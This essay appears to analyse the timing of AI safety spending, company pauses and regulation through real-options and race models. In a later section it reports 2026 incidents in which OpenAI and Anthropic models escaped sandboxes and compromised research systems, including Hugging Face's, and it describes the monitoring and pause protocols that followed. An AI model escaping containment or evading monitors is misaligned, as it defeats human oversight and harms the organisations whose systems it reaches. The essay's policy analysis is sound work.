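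Progress inside companies may also stay private. Toner and colleagues think AI research could accelerate enormously in secret, with few visible effects until the resulting systems begin to operate outside the company. Suppose a company uses a model internally for six months before releasing it. At the current doubling time, its internal horizon would be about three times the public one, and a planner who counted on nine months before the 160-hour threshold would have about three. Even an assessment done inside the company may not make this progress public. Anthropic redacted parts of METR's report, although METR could disclose that there were redactions. Chan and colleagues suggest confidential reports to governments, perhaps combined across the industry to protect commercial secrets. These would shorten the detection delay for officials but not for funders.

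Companies may also weaken a trigger once following it puts them at a disadvantage. Mengesha and colleagues argue that without verification and enforcement, pressure to keep up with rivals tends to defeat voluntary restraint. A company can weaken a trigger without rewriting the threshold by accepting weak evidence that its model remains below it. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February report on the risk from automated research and found that it did not adequately support its conclusion. The report relied partly on a staff survey that METR considered weak evidence, and it did not account for the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it. Within months, METR found signs of such a speed-up at Anthropic.

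Some revisions are made in good faith. The Environment Agency also changed its deadlines, but it moved them earlier, and it did so in a scheduled public review where it gave its reasons. An AI company could do something similar by letting stricter triggers take effect immediately and looser ones only after six months and an outside review. This would prevent it from relaxing a threshold for a model it was about to release.

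Some early arrivals may come without any sign. If a quarter of them do, and the signpost in the example catches 80 per cent of the rest, it detects 60 per cent overall and its value falls from 1.74 to 0.72. If more than a third come without a sign, the chance of early arrival exceeds 20 per cent even when no alarm has sounded, and the planner should still keep the core team.

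## How much should a funder spend now, and how much keep back?

A funder can act on a trigger only if it still has money when the trigger goes off. But money still unspent when AI systems cross the capability threshold may never do any good. The funder therefore has to weigh what its savings can earn against the chance that AI systems will cross the threshold before the money is spent.

### The hold-or-spend rule

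Suppose a funder keeps $100 for a year at a return of 7 per cent. The money grows to $107, but it is useful only if AI systems have not crossed the threshold by then. If the chance of crossing it that year (the hazard rate) is 3 per cent, the expected useful amount is $107 × 0.97 = $103.79, so holding is better than spending the $100 now. If the chance is 20 per cent, the expected useful amount is $107 × 0.80 = $85.60, so spending now is better.

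Good opportunities may also dwindle, for instance because other donors fund the best projects first. Holding the next dollar pays only if

return > hazard rate + yearly decline in opportunities

With a 7 per cent return and a 3 per cent hazard rate, waiting is better than spending now if funding opportunities decline by less than about 4 per cent a year. If the hazard rate is 20 per cent, waiting is worse even if opportunities stay as good as they are now. The rule is approximate at high hazard rates, and the exact return needed to break even in this second case is 25 per cent.

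If the hazard rate falls over time, the better choice can change from spending to holding. In the earlier model with an easy and a hard case, the rate starts at 27.5 per cent and drops below 7 per cent after about seven years without the threshold arriving, and from then on holding beats spending. Holding money through those first seven years would still be a mistake. A dollar held that long is worth only 60 cents in expectation, because the threshold will probably have arrived first. Since the hazard rate never falls below 5 per cent, a held dollar takes about 35 years to catch up with one spent today, and it never catches up if opportunities decline by 2 per cent a year.

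The rule covers only the next dollar. A funder who spent everything in one year would soon run out of good projects, so most of the money has to wait its turn. *Estimating the philanthropic discount rate* gives a formula, which goes back to the economist Frank Ramsey in 1928, for the share of a fund to spend each year:

share = (rη − r + δ)/η

Here r is the return, δ is the discount rate (in this case the hazard rate), and η measures how quickly returns to spending diminish, with η = 1 for logarithmic returns. The table uses r = 7 per cent.

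| Returns to spending | Share at a 3% hazard rate | Share at a 20% hazard rate |
|---|---|---|
| Diminish slowly (η = 0.7) | 1.3% | 25.6% |
| Logarithmic (η = 1) | 3.0% | 20.0% |
| Diminish quickly (η = 2) | 5.0% | 13.5% |

With logarithmic returns, the share of the fund to spend each year equals the hazard rate, whatever the money earns. If the hazard rate changes over time, the share is one divided by the expected remaining wait. In the two-case model that wait is 11 years, so the funder should spend about 9 per cent of the fund a year. After four quiet years the expected wait is 17.5 years and the rate falls to 5.7 per cent. A $100 million fund would start by spending about $9 million a year and later slow to under $6 million. The starting rate is far below the initial hazard rate of 27.5 per cent because the money may have to last for decades if the problem is hard.

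### Does work gain or lose value by waiting?

The rule uses a single number for the decline in opportunities, but the decline differs between kinds of work. As Ord explains in his 2014 article on the timing of labour, people see distant threats less clearly, so someone who does specific research decades early may study the wrong risk, the wrong part of the right risk, or a problem that others would have solved anyway. He thought it quite plausible that such research was worth less than a tenth of the same work done later.

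Other work is more valuable when done early. Course-setting, or finding out whether a field is heading in the right direction, saves more effort the sooner it happens. Self-improvement, such as getting a degree or running an organisation better, brings benefits over all the years that remain. Growth can multiply the labour available later. Ord thought an hour of early movement-building could very well produce a hundred hours of later work, though growing too fast can change a movement's values or make it collapse. Ord was least sure about serial depth, the need to finish one step before starting the next, because the business examples covered only a couple of years.

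Nearsightedness can justify holding money, but only when the hazard rate is low. If research becomes ten times as valuable over 25 years, that is a rise of just under 10 per cent a year. Adding a 7 per cent return gives about 17 per cent, which is well above a hazard rate of 3 per cent but below one of 20 per cent.

When Ord wrote in 2014, surveyed experts gave a median date of 2040 for roughly human-level AI, about 26 years away. Ord's own median for transformative AI is now 2038, 12 years away, and other forecasters expect it much sooner. Researchers can also study systems that already act as agents, so they need to guess less about what the danger will look like. Both changes favour paying for specific research now. Recruiting more people still deserves money, but a programme that takes ten years to multiply its members is a riskier investment than it was in 2014.

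### A model from 2022

Cook and Corlouer (2022), in *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, combined these considerations in one model. A single funder controls all the money for AI safety and divides it each year between research, influence over AI developers, and savings. With the default values, the three stocks change each year as follows:

money: rM − x − y

research: x^0.3 − 0.03R

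influence: c·y^0.2·I^0.3 − 0.25I

M, R and I are the stocks of money, research and influence, x and y are the yearly spending on research and influence, and c scales how much influence a dollar buys. The exponents are small, so returns diminish steeply. Doubling research spending, for example, produces only 1.23 times as much new research. Influence loses half its value in 2.8 years, and competition makes it more expensive.

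Research and influence together determine how prepared the world is, and the chance of a good outcome rises along an S-shaped curve as preparation increases. The funder chooses the spending schedule that maximises this chance, averaged over the possible arrival dates of advanced AI. The table gives the approximate best annual spending rate for 2022 to 2030, as a share of capital.

| Difficulty of making AI safe | Median arrival 2030 | Median arrival 2040 | Median arrival 2050 |
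|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 25% | 18% | 15% |
| Medium | 30% | 12% | 10% |
| Hard | 35% | 8% | 5% |

If the safety problem is harder, the best spending rate is higher when AI is close but lower when AI is distant. A funder with a hard problem and plenty of time does better by saving until it can afford the level of spending where extra money helps most. With a median arrival date of 2030, it doesn't have time to do this.

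Safety funders were then spending at most about 3 per cent of their capital a year. Cook also ran the model with uncertainty about nearly every input. In that version, the best fixed rate was 4 to 6 per cent a year, and the best two-stage plan was to spend about 8 per cent a year until 2030 and 6 per cent afterwards. That is close to the 9 per cent from the two-case model, which uses quite different assumptions.

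*How important are accurate AI timelines for the optimal spending schedule* (Cook, 2022) considers a funder who is nearly certain of the wrong date and then switches to the right schedule. The funder gains 40 per cent if AI is coming sooner than it thought and 20 per cent if AI is coming later. On Cook's numbers, expecting AI too late is the worse mistake, so a funder who can't decide between two schedules should lean towards the faster one.

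The model is now mainly of historical interest, because its most important inputs are out of date:

- The forecasting site Metaculus gave a median date of 2040 for artificial general intelligence. Several leading forecasters now expect comparable AI around 2030 or earlier, which would move the funder towards the left-hand column.
- The starting capital was $4 billion, based on a community worth $32.3 billion. More than half of that was the fortune of Sam Bankman-Fried, whose cryptocurrency exchange FTX went bankrupt within weeks.
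- Capital was growing by 20 per cent a year, a rate estimated partly from the same fortune. Today its growth depends heavily on the value of AI companies.
- The model left out research that the funder did not pay for, which Cook and Corlouer expected to be its biggest weakness. By 2026, most safety papers at leading machine-learning conferences had no known connection to a safety organisation or funder.

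Some of the model's roughly 40 inputs were weak from the start, as Cook spent as little as five minutes on some of them. The direction of the result is more trustworthy than the percentages, because a nearer date also favours faster spending in the simple rule.

### The case for patience

The economist Philip Trammell is known for advising the opposite, that many donors should invest their money and give much later. 80,000 Hours' *Phil Trammell on how becoming a 'patient philanthropist' might allow you to do more good* illustrates the appeal with an example in which $1,000 invested at 5 per cent grows to more than $125,000 in one century and about $17 million in two centuries.

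Trammell (2020), in *Discounting for patient philanthropists*, also considers how donors with different levels of patience affect one another. If impatient donors will fund the early years anyway, a patient donor can do more by saving for the later years they neglect. Trammell has suggested that if two donors start with equal funds, the patient one might wait about fifty years before spending.

Trammell and the 2022 model differ on the hazard rate. Money invested at 5 per cent a year grows 11.5-fold in fifty years. With a hazard rate of 3 per cent a year, the chance that the threshold has not been crossed by then is 22 per cent, so the expected gain is about 2.5-fold. With a rate of 20 per cent, that chance is about 1 in 70,000. Waiting to spend can therefore be right for a cause such as global poverty and wrong for AI safety, even if the future is valued equally in both cases.

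*Two arguments against patient philanthropy* objects that recipients can invest too. If poor people received $10 billion today and earned 7 per cent a year on it, they would have $8.68 trillion in 2126. Safety grants that train people or build organisations can also grow in value after the donor has given the money away.

Trammell's point about other donors still applies to AI safety. Suppose the field receives $1 billion a year today but would receive only $200 million a year after a decade without a crossing. A donor with $10 million could add 1 per cent to the field's annual funding now or, if investment returns doubled the money, 10 per cent then. The two-case model gives a 31 per cent chance of a decade without a crossing, so with logarithmic returns, waiting is worth about three times as much as spending now. But if the field's funding stayed at $1 billion, waiting would be worth only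 0.6 times as much. A small donor should therefore hold money for a stall only if it expects larger donors to leave.

All of this assumes that money loses its use at the threshold. In Forethought's *How Philanthropy Might Help Us Reach Better Futures* (2026), MacAskill and Taylor discuss spending philanthropic money on AI labour while AI is rapidly improving itself, and even after it has far surpassed people. The model in *How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety?* likewise gives some value to money left over after advanced AI arrives. If money keeps a share k of its usefulness, the rule becomes

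return > hazard rate × (1 − k) + yearly decline in opportunities

At a hazard rate of 20 per cent and a return of 7 per cent, holding money back is better than spending it now only if k, the share of its usefulness that money keeps after the threshold, is above 65 per cent. Money could stay that useful to a donor who cares about how people share the benefits of AI. It is much less likely to stay that useful to a donor who wants to prevent a takeover, because the takeover may happen at the threshold.

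### How much should society spend in total?

Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, suggests that the field has nowhere near enough money. If so, a funder has no reason to hold back on the grounds that the field already has enough. American agencies value a life at about $10 million when they set safety rules. At that value, removing a 1 per cent risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than a year's economic output per person.

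In the main case, AI has a 1 per cent chance of causing human extinction after ten years. Spending can remove at most half of that risk, and spending a full year's GDP would remove half of the removable part. Under these assumptions, the best level of spending is 15.8 per cent of GDP every year, even without counting future generations. Across 10 million simulations with varied assumptions, the best level averaged 8.1 per cent of GDP, and it was at least 1 per cent in 65 per cent of the runs.

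The best level was zero in 33 per cent of the runs. Jones shows that spending nothing is best when roughly

effectiveness × years available × value of removing the risk < 1

where the value is a multiple of one year's GDP. In the main case this is 0.5 × 10 × 0.6 = 3. If spending were a fifth as effective, it would be 0.6, and society should spend nothing. The effectiveness figure is therefore crucial, and it is an assumption rather than a measurement.

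The best rate of spending depends less on when the danger comes than one might expect. It is 15.8 per cent of GDP a year if the danger comes in 10 years, and only slightly higher, at 16.9 per cent, if it comes in 5. If the danger comes in 20 years, the rate falls to 10.2 per cent, but society pays it for longer, so the total is just over two years' GDP, compared with about 85 per cent of one year's GDP in the 5-year case.

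One per cent of American GDP is nearly $300 billion, about 160 times the $1.85 billion that the funders on Manifund's list expect to give in 2026. The actual gap is smaller, because the list leaves out what companies and governments spend themselves, and Jones doesn't show that researchers could use $300 billion well. Still, the gap is so large that it is hard to argue the field as a whole has too much money. A shortage of people and organisations to spend the money is a better reason for holding some back.

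### How fast can funders spend?

Coefficient Giving has decided to spend quickly. In August 2026 it committed $352 million to AI safety, security and growing the field, about as much as in all of 2025. It argues that organisations need time to hire and plan, so money they receive today is worth more than money in two years.

The argument is sound where there is a limit to how fast organisations can grow. Suppose an organisation spends $10 million a year and can grow by half each year without losing quality. If it starts growing now, it can use almost $34 million a year in three years. If its funder waits two years first, it can use only $15 million a year by then, however much the funder has saved.

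Coefficient Giving's pace of spending is hard to compare with the rates in the 2022 model. The $1 billion it expects to commit in 2026 would be 25 per cent of the $4 billion of capital assumed in that model. But donors' fortunes have changed so much since then that the true rate could be far lower.

Much more money may be on the way. *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) reports that Alexander Berger, chief executive of Coefficient Giving, expects AI wealth to add roughly $40 billion a year to American philanthropy. If 2 per cent of that went to AI safety, it would add $800 million a year. Berger's projection depended on Anthropic and OpenAI selling shares to the public, and Anthropic has since done so. Coefficient Giving also relies less on its original backer than it used to. Its *2025 Letter from the CEO* reports that other donors provided over $200 million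 of its giving that year, more than double the previous figure.

This wealth could also shrink. Chen (2026) asked in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking* how likely the leading AI companies are to lose about 80 per cent of their value within two years. One commenter passed on an estimate of 10 per cent but leaned towards a higher figure. At 10 per cent, the expected loss is about 4 per cent a year, which would cancel more than half of a 7 per cent return. Another comment was that money may be worth much less after such a fall anyway, because AI would be less urgent. That is true of money for emergency work but not for slow research, which would lose its other donors at the same time.

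For now, funders are short of people to give the money away. Coefficient Giving says staff time is the main obstacle to doing more. It has shortened its investigations, and a typical grant now needs approval from only one person besides its investigator. Twelve days after the first conversation, it approved $10 million for an institute that encourages top mathematicians to work on AI safety.

*Middle Powers and Transformative AI* (2026), from the smaller funder Astralis Foundation, offered about $10 million in grants, mostly of $100,000 to $2 million, and promised decisions within eight weeks. Another fund, listed on Manifund, offers grants of $5,000 to $200,000 but may pay late because it is reorganising. Governments could add far more but have so far put little into the institutions that test AI. America's Center for AI Standards and Innovation has a budget of $15 million. Coefficient Giving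 committed about that much every day and a half in August, although some of those commitments will cover several years.

### Grants that leave room to change

Funders can also choose how firmly to commit each grant.

| Design | What the funder commits | Where it fits | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staged grant | One step at a time | New teams and untested methods | Insecure jobs and repeated reviews |
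| Standby fund | Money that it releases at a preset trigger | Work that can start within weeks | The alarm may come late or not at all |
| Multi-year core support | Several years of general funding | Established organisations | Later payments may come after the threshold |

The choice between staged grants and core support depends mostly on how much the funder doubts the recipient. Suppose an organisation costs $4 million a year for three years, and there is a 40 per cent chance that a review after the first year will show its work to be useless. Staging the grant saves 0.4 × 8 = $3.2 million on average. But if insecure funding also makes a good organisation 20 per cent less productive, staging is worthwhile only if a good year's work is worth less than about $9 million. If the chance of failure is only 10 per cent, staging saves $0.8 million, which is less than the value of the lost work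 for any organisation worth funding. Staging also takes up grantmakers' time, which the largest funder is short of.

Coefficient Giving has made long commitments to several established groups, including more than $70 million over two years to Redwood Research, which studies how to control AI systems that may be misaligned. A model of a different setting suggests that committing early need not sacrifice much. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) considers an AI company that divides its computing power between customers, safety research and improving its models. If the company keeps these shares constant, it loses little by setting them before anyone knows which safety technology will work, unless the safety work also speeds up capabilities.

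Standby funds can be valuable, but they should be small. Cook and Corlouer considered a "fire alarm" that reveals exactly when advanced AI will arrive. A funder that could spend 10 per cent of its money in the last six months did 36 per cent better than one without an alarm. Cook and Corlouer also assumed that money spent late achieves very little, because few people would have the access and skills to use it. On their figures, a standby fund one-tenth the size would buy 89 per cent as much research and 79 per cent as much influence.

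The hope of a warning doesn't justify keeping back most of a fund either. If 60 per cent of crossings come with a warning, and money spent after a warning does half as much good, then k is 0.3, but holding requires 0.65 at a hazard rate of 20 per cent. A funder with a standby fund also needs to approve projects in advance, because an eight-week decision would use up almost a third of a six-month warning.

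A funder can combine core support with a trigger. It could promise an organisation $12 million over three years and let it spend the remaining money faster if an agreed signpost reaches its trigger value. If this happened at the end of the first year, the organisation could spend $8 million in the second year instead of $4 million. It would already have the staff and plans that a new grantee would still need to put together.

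## What can a company do when rivals may not wait?

Unlike a funder, an AI company that waits may lose customers to a rival, which reduces the value of waiting. In the widget factory example, the firm expects $300 if it builds today and $386 if it waits a year for news about the price. If there is a chance c that a rival builds during that year and takes the whole market, waiting is worth $386 × (1 − c), which is less than $300 once c exceeds 22 per cent.

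The rival faces the same choice. If each firm expects the other to build in a year, each does better by building a little sooner. Economists study such races with option games, which combine real options with game theory. In the standard versions, firms keep moving earlier until being first is worth no more than being second, and by then they have lost the benefit of waiting. But as Tan recounts, Weeds found in 2002 that both firms may hold back before racing if the technology is uncertain enough.

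### Why both sides deploy at a loss

In those models, a firm that fails loses only its own investment. Tan considers a race between two players to deploy artificial general intelligence (AI that can do all human mental work), in which failure harms everyone, including the player who waited. Tan mainly has the United States and China in mind, but the reasoning also applies to companies.

More safety research makes the AI more likely to be aligned with its developers' aims. After τ years of research, the chance is

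π = 1 − e^(−gτ)

where g is the speed of learning. The first to deploy is the leader and the other is the follower. Their payoffs are

leader: (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I

follower: SπV − (1 − π)D

V is the value of aligned AI, S is the follower's share of it, D is each player's loss in a catastrophe, and I is the leader's cost. Suppose V is 100, D is 200, I is 10, π is 60 per cent and S is 0. The leader's expected payoff is 60 − 80 − 10 = −30, and the follower's is −80.

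Both players would be better off if neither deployed, which would give each a payoff of 0. But a player who is sure that the other will deploy goes first, because going first yields −30 instead of −80. The advantage of going first is πV − I = 50, which does not depend on D. If the catastrophe were ten times worse, the payoffs would be −750 and −800, and going first would still be better by 50.

Tan expresses this as a set of thresholds for V. The table gives them for the example.

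| Reason to deploy | Formula when S = 0 | Value of AI needed |
|---|---|---|
| To beat the rival | I/π | 17 |
| To cover the leader's own expected loss | [I + (1 − π)D]/π | 150 |
| To cover both players' expected losses | [I + 2(1 − π)D]/π | 283 |

Tan calls the range between the first two thresholds, here 17 to 150, the "suicide region". A worse catastrophe widens this range because it raises the upper threshold but not the lower one.

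Waiting would be worthwhile if each player could rely on the other to wait. With g at 0.5 a year, seven more months of safety research would raise π to 70 per cent, and the leader would break even. After 19 months, π would be 82 per cent and the two players combined would break even.

The pressure to go first is greater if a player thinks its own AI is safer than its rival's, because going first then also reduces the chance of catastrophe. This adds D × (π of its own AI − π of the rival's) to the advantage of going first. If the rival's π is 50 per cent, this adds 20, twice the cost of deploying, so the player would go first even if the AI had no commercial value. The players most worried about catastrophe can therefore have the strongest reason to race. Tan finds this reasoning in how the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have justified competing.

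### Policies that change the payoffs

To stop the race in the example, a policy has to cancel the advantage of 50. Tan considers several:

- **Liability.** A penalty of 125 that the leader pays only if the AI proves misaligned has an expected cost of 0.4 × 125 = 50. To make the leader wait until deployment is worthwhile for both players at any V, the penalty must be 2D, or 400. Nobody could pay a penalty on that scale for a global catastrophe, as Tan concedes. Tan therefore suggests collateral that a company posts in advance and forfeits if it deploys without independent safety certification, whether or not harm follows. Because that loss is certain, collateral of 50 would be enough here.
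- **Sharing the prize.** If the follower is guaranteed about 42 per cent of the gains, going first brings no advantage. Companies could agree to this through a windfall clause, a promise to share extreme profits.
- **Verification.** A player that can see its rival is years behind has no reason to hurry. But one that sees its rival about to deploy may rush out an unsafe system, so Tan would combine verification with prize-sharing.

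A smaller disaster that served as a warning would slow this race only if it led governments to change the payoffs. It would raise both players' estimates of D, but D cancels out.

### What the model can't tell a company

In Tan's model, V follows a random path, as in McDonald and Siegel's real options formula, but the thresholds come from comparing fixed payoffs at the moment of deployment, so they don't depend on volatility or growth. Tan acknowledges this and doesn't work out the best deployment date or the price of waiting, leaving both to later work. The model shows why a race can be harmful, but a company can't use it to work out how many months to wait or what a six-month lead is worth.

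The result also depends on each player being certain that the other will deploy. Suppose that if the company waits, the rival deploys with probability q, and otherwise nobody deploys. Waiting is worth −80q, and deploying is better only if q exceeds 30 ÷ 80, or 37.5 per cent. If D is ten times larger, q has to exceed 94 per cent. So the size of the catastrophe does deter a company that thinks its rival might hold back. Tan contrasts the model with a RAND study by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, in which players choose whether to race. In that study, mutual restraint can last if the expected harm exceeds the prize for being first.

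More rivals make restraint harder. If three rivals each independently have a 20 per cent chance of deploying, the chance that at least one does is 49 per cent. That is above the 37.5 per cent threshold, so the company deploys, even though each rival will probably wait.

### Limits on danger and limits on delay

A company that slows down also has to decide what to do with the computing power it frees. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan (2026) again splits a laboratory's chips three ways. At full speed, 45 per cent go to customers, 50 per cent to model improvement and 5 per cent to safety research. Safety research lowers the risk from every later model, but nobody has measured by how much, a quantity Gan calls the productivity of safety research.

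A risk ceiling limits the chance of catastrophe in any month but leaves the delay uncertain. To keep a rival from overtaking, a company can set a development deadline, which limits how late any milestone can be but leaves the risk uncertain. In Gan's scenario, a company that keeps to the ceiling falls 12 months behind if safety research is as productive as assumed, 25 months if it is half as productive, and 52 if it is a quarter as productive.

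The scenario uses judgements by the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*. In this scenario, AI developed at full speed takes 18 months to go from automating software engineering to outperforming top experts at almost everything. There is a 75 per cent chance that people permanently lose control of it. The ceiling is about 1.6 per cent a month for each of three companies.

Safety research has to halve the final model's danger almost six times to bring it under the ceiling. With every chip used for safety research, each halving takes 2.9 months, so all of them take about 17 months. A deadline that allows a year's delay gives the company 30 months in total. If safety research is less than 57 per cent as productive as assumed, no plan can meet both the ceiling and the deadline. If the company can fall only one month behind, that threshold rises to 90 per cent.

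Under Gan's own plan, the laboratory puts every chip into safety research for up to a year and then resumes development. Its computing power doubles every six months, so after a year it can repeat its original research path with an eighth of its chips instead of half, and use the rest for safety. The plan meets both limits if productivity is at least 69 per cent of the assumed level. At that level, the chance of catastrophe is 8 per cent.

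In that version, however, customers get nothing for 30 months, which few companies could survive. If the laboratory can be sure that safety research is as productive as assumed, customers lose as little as 4.1 per cent of the value of five years' service, compared with 13 per cent otherwise. Measuring that productivity is therefore a valuable safety investment.

### When is a month's pause worth its cost?

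Gan also gives a rule for the safety value of a pause:

value of a month = m × A − w

A is the total hazard still ahead, m is the fraction of it that a month of safety research removes, and w is the hazard of using the current model for that month. At the start of the scenario, A is 1.386, which corresponds to a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe. With m at 0.086 and w at 0.002, a month's pause reduces the total hazard by a net 0.117, which lowers the chance of catastrophe to about 72 per cent.

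The value of pausing falls over time and turns negative after about 16 of the 18 months. By then the current model is itself dangerous, and new knowledge can reduce little of the remaining hazard. A company that moves its research chips to safety work during the pause learns more than twice as fast, so the first month is worth 0.255. If safety research achieves nothing, m is zero and pausing only adds danger. The rule assumes that the company later resumes at its original pace.

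A company could have reason to pause later, when stronger models can help with the research. If research becomes three times as productive over the 18 months and half of the early knowledge goes out of date, the best 12-month pause begins in month 9. But that pause still leaves a 27 per cent chance of catastrophe, compared with 30 per cent for an immediate pause, so the benefit of waiting is small.

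These figures are based on judgement. Gan derived the assumed productivity from the AI Futures Project's guess that strict oversight would reduce the risk to 40 per cent, while AI researchers surveyed about the risk itself gave median estimates of 5 to 10 per cent. The numbers are less useful than the rule that a company should pause while its current model is still fairly safe and use the time for safety work.

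### OpenAI's pauses

OpenAI paused some of its most advanced work twice in 2026, each time after its models escaped their restrictions. In July, during internal tests of hacking skill, models with reduced safeguards broke out of their isolated environment and compromised parts of OpenAI's research systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, according to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*.

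In August, OpenAI also found that Astra might meet its "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes how the company paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. It kept its largest planned run on hold for longer, while smaller runs provided evidence about how the models behaved.

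OpenAI used the time to better isolate its research systems and extend its monitoring. The monitoring is meant to alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting something worrying. If they can't confirm within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false, they are expected to pause the work.

On 20 September an agent found a gap in the network restrictions and reached a public chatbot. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) reports that OpenAI had assumed the model couldn't reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded. The first assumption was wrong, but the monitoring did raise an alarm within 15 minutes, according to the Beijing newspaper 北京商报's *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026).

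OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models and barred them from using tools. It said it would resume once it had confirmed the repair and tested the system against further attacks. Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026) reports that work restarted in offline environments on 1 October, after 11 days. By November, OpenAI could stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order.

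Both pauses were short because OpenAI was mostly repairing known faults. Neither addressed the broader worry of its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, quoted in Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026), that no laboratory has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at maximum speed for much longer. According to *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, OpenAI now thinks companies should have to document the safety of a frontier reinforcement learning run before continuing it, which would make them look for faults before an escape reveals them.

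### "Pacing the Frontier"

On 28 July, AI company employees published "Pacing the Frontier", a statement that Fortune (2026) reported had more than 1,200 signatories, including Pachocki and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and governance tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the statement, according to SmarterX, which publishes AI analysis.

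The statement argues that society may need "the option to buy time" (quoted in Reece, 2026), but it does not call for an immediate pause. In effect, it asks governments to buy a real option by paying for monitoring and agreements they may never use. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, the blogger thezvi argues for starting early because, without this groundwork, countries and companies may be unable to coordinate when they need to, or may have to use much worse methods.

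### What should a company buy now?

Until such tools exist, each company has to choose its own safety investments. Some are useful whether key capabilities arrive early or stall, and others depend on a particular capability.

| Safety investment | If key capabilities arrive early | If they stall | Who pays first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security and isolation | Limits what unwatched agents can reach | Contains models whose hacking skills are improving anyway | The company, in engineering time and delayed research |
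| Monitoring | Catches misbehaviour during long tasks | Catches it in today's agents | The company, in computing power |
| Incident response | Stops a failure before it spreads | Does the same for present systems | The company, though outsiders bear some of the harm |
| Repeated testing after release | Essential if models learn on the job | Finds little if models stay the same | The company, permanently |
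| Tests of week-long office work | Essential before agents work unwatched | Too hard to tell models apart | The company, before it has a product to sell |

The events of 2026 support paying for the first three now. OpenAI's models escaped their restrictions even though neither continual learning nor reliable computer use had been solved.

Monitoring is expensive because it uses roughly 20 per cent as much computing power as the work it covers. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that OpenAI won't bill customers for it, so at first either investors pay or researchers have fewer chips. Security has the strongest business case, because it also protects the company's own models from theft. Companies are more likely to underspend on monitoring and incident response, which largely protect outsiders such as Hugging Face.

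A company can start with a prototype when an investment depends on one capability. Suppose a full system for retesting models after release costs 10 today, while a prototype costs 3 and finishing it later costs another 9. If p is the chance that the company will need the full system, the prototype route costs 3 + 9p on average, which is cheaper when p is below about 78 per cent. This only works if the company can finish the system before it releases a model that learns.

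Limited use by staff can reveal which tests are missing. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how OpenAI gave some staff a model trained for long tasks, and the model failed in ways that existing tests had not detected. OpenAI withdrew access, built new tests and monitoring from those failures, and restored limited access. But internal use also carries risk, since the Hugging Face incident also began inside the company.

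### Does restraint just hand the lead to others?

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes a growing consensus among AI developers that progress may soon have to slow, but that no lab can slow down alone without losing ground to rivals. This is a serious objection to slowing down alone. When OpenAI paused in August, Anthropic said it did not need to slow down.

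Still, a short pause delays the final milestone by less than the length of the pause, because chips keep arriving. In Gan's scenario, a laboratory that pauses for a month at the start and then gives research its usual share of the larger chip supply reaches the final milestone about 11 days late. After a 12-month pause, it arrives about five months late. But the laboratory is a full month or year behind when it resumes, so a close rival could overtake it in the meantime. The calculation also assumes that the laboratory keeps its customers and can go on buying chips.

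OpenAI's two pauses lasted about 25 days in total, and its experience suggests that a leading company can survive pauses of that length. If all its progress had stopped for those 25 days, its models' time horizons would have been about 15 per cent shorter than otherwise, based on METR's doubling time of 3.6 months. OpenAI still released Astra in early September, but that is weak evidence about the pauses' full effect, because the delay to its largest run would affect later models rather than Astra.

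Rivals sometimes slow down. 北京商报 reports that Anthropic moved about 150 engineers to safety and reliability work and paused non-essential training after finding three escapes in a review of more than 141,000 cybersecurity test runs. This shows that a company can have its own reasons to slow down, which lowers q, the chance that it will race whatever others do. It doesn't show that restraint spreads, because Anthropic seems to have been reacting to its own incidents rather than to OpenAI's example.

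A company can also try to lower q directly. It could promise to slow down if named rivals do the same, and let outsiders verify that it has slowed down. OpenAI has begun to admit outside assessors, including METR and Apollo Research. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* provides for a secure on-site environment and disclosure of conflicts of interest. Assessors who can check safeguards could also check whether a company has paused, if the agreement gave them access to training records.

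The objection is therefore a weak argument against monitoring, security and pauses of a few weeks, but a much stronger one against a year of safety research like the one in Gan's plan. A company with a lead of a few months would lose it during that year unless its rivals slowed down too.

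## When should governments legislate, and what should they build first?

A government can make every developer under its authority slow down or submit to testing at the same time, which no single company can do. But laws take a long time to pass and come into force, and legislators who write one before they understand the technology may get it wrong.

### The case for waiting

In *The Value of Waiting*, an essay for the American Enterprise Institute think tank, Rinehart (2025) applies real options to AI bills. A regulator that waits can still act later, when it knows more, and passing a rule now would give up some of that freedom. Rinehart argues that when technology outpaces the law, governments should often wait to see where problems arise rather than rush to close the gap. As with any real option, waiting is worthwhile only if laws are hard to reverse and legislators learn something useful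 in the meantime.

Rinehart adds that AI is still governed while legislators wait. The US federal government already has more than 500 relevant regulations, standards and other documents, along with powers to protect consumers and recall products. For existential risks, Rinehart thinks that detection matters more than prevention, and that rules against speculative dangers should come from the federal government rather than hurried state bills.

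Detection also needs preparation, however, because somebody has to hire the testers, buy the computing power and obtain access to the models. Product recalls are also little help with a model that has not been released to customers, and the break-out that reached Hugging Face in July 2026 began in OpenAI's internal tests.

### What a year's delay costs

Suppose a law takes 18 months to come into force. A well-designed law is worth 50 if it is in force before AI systems cross the threshold, and nothing if it comes too late. A badly designed law is worth −30 whenever it starts. Legislators who act today have a 40 per cent chance of designing the law badly.

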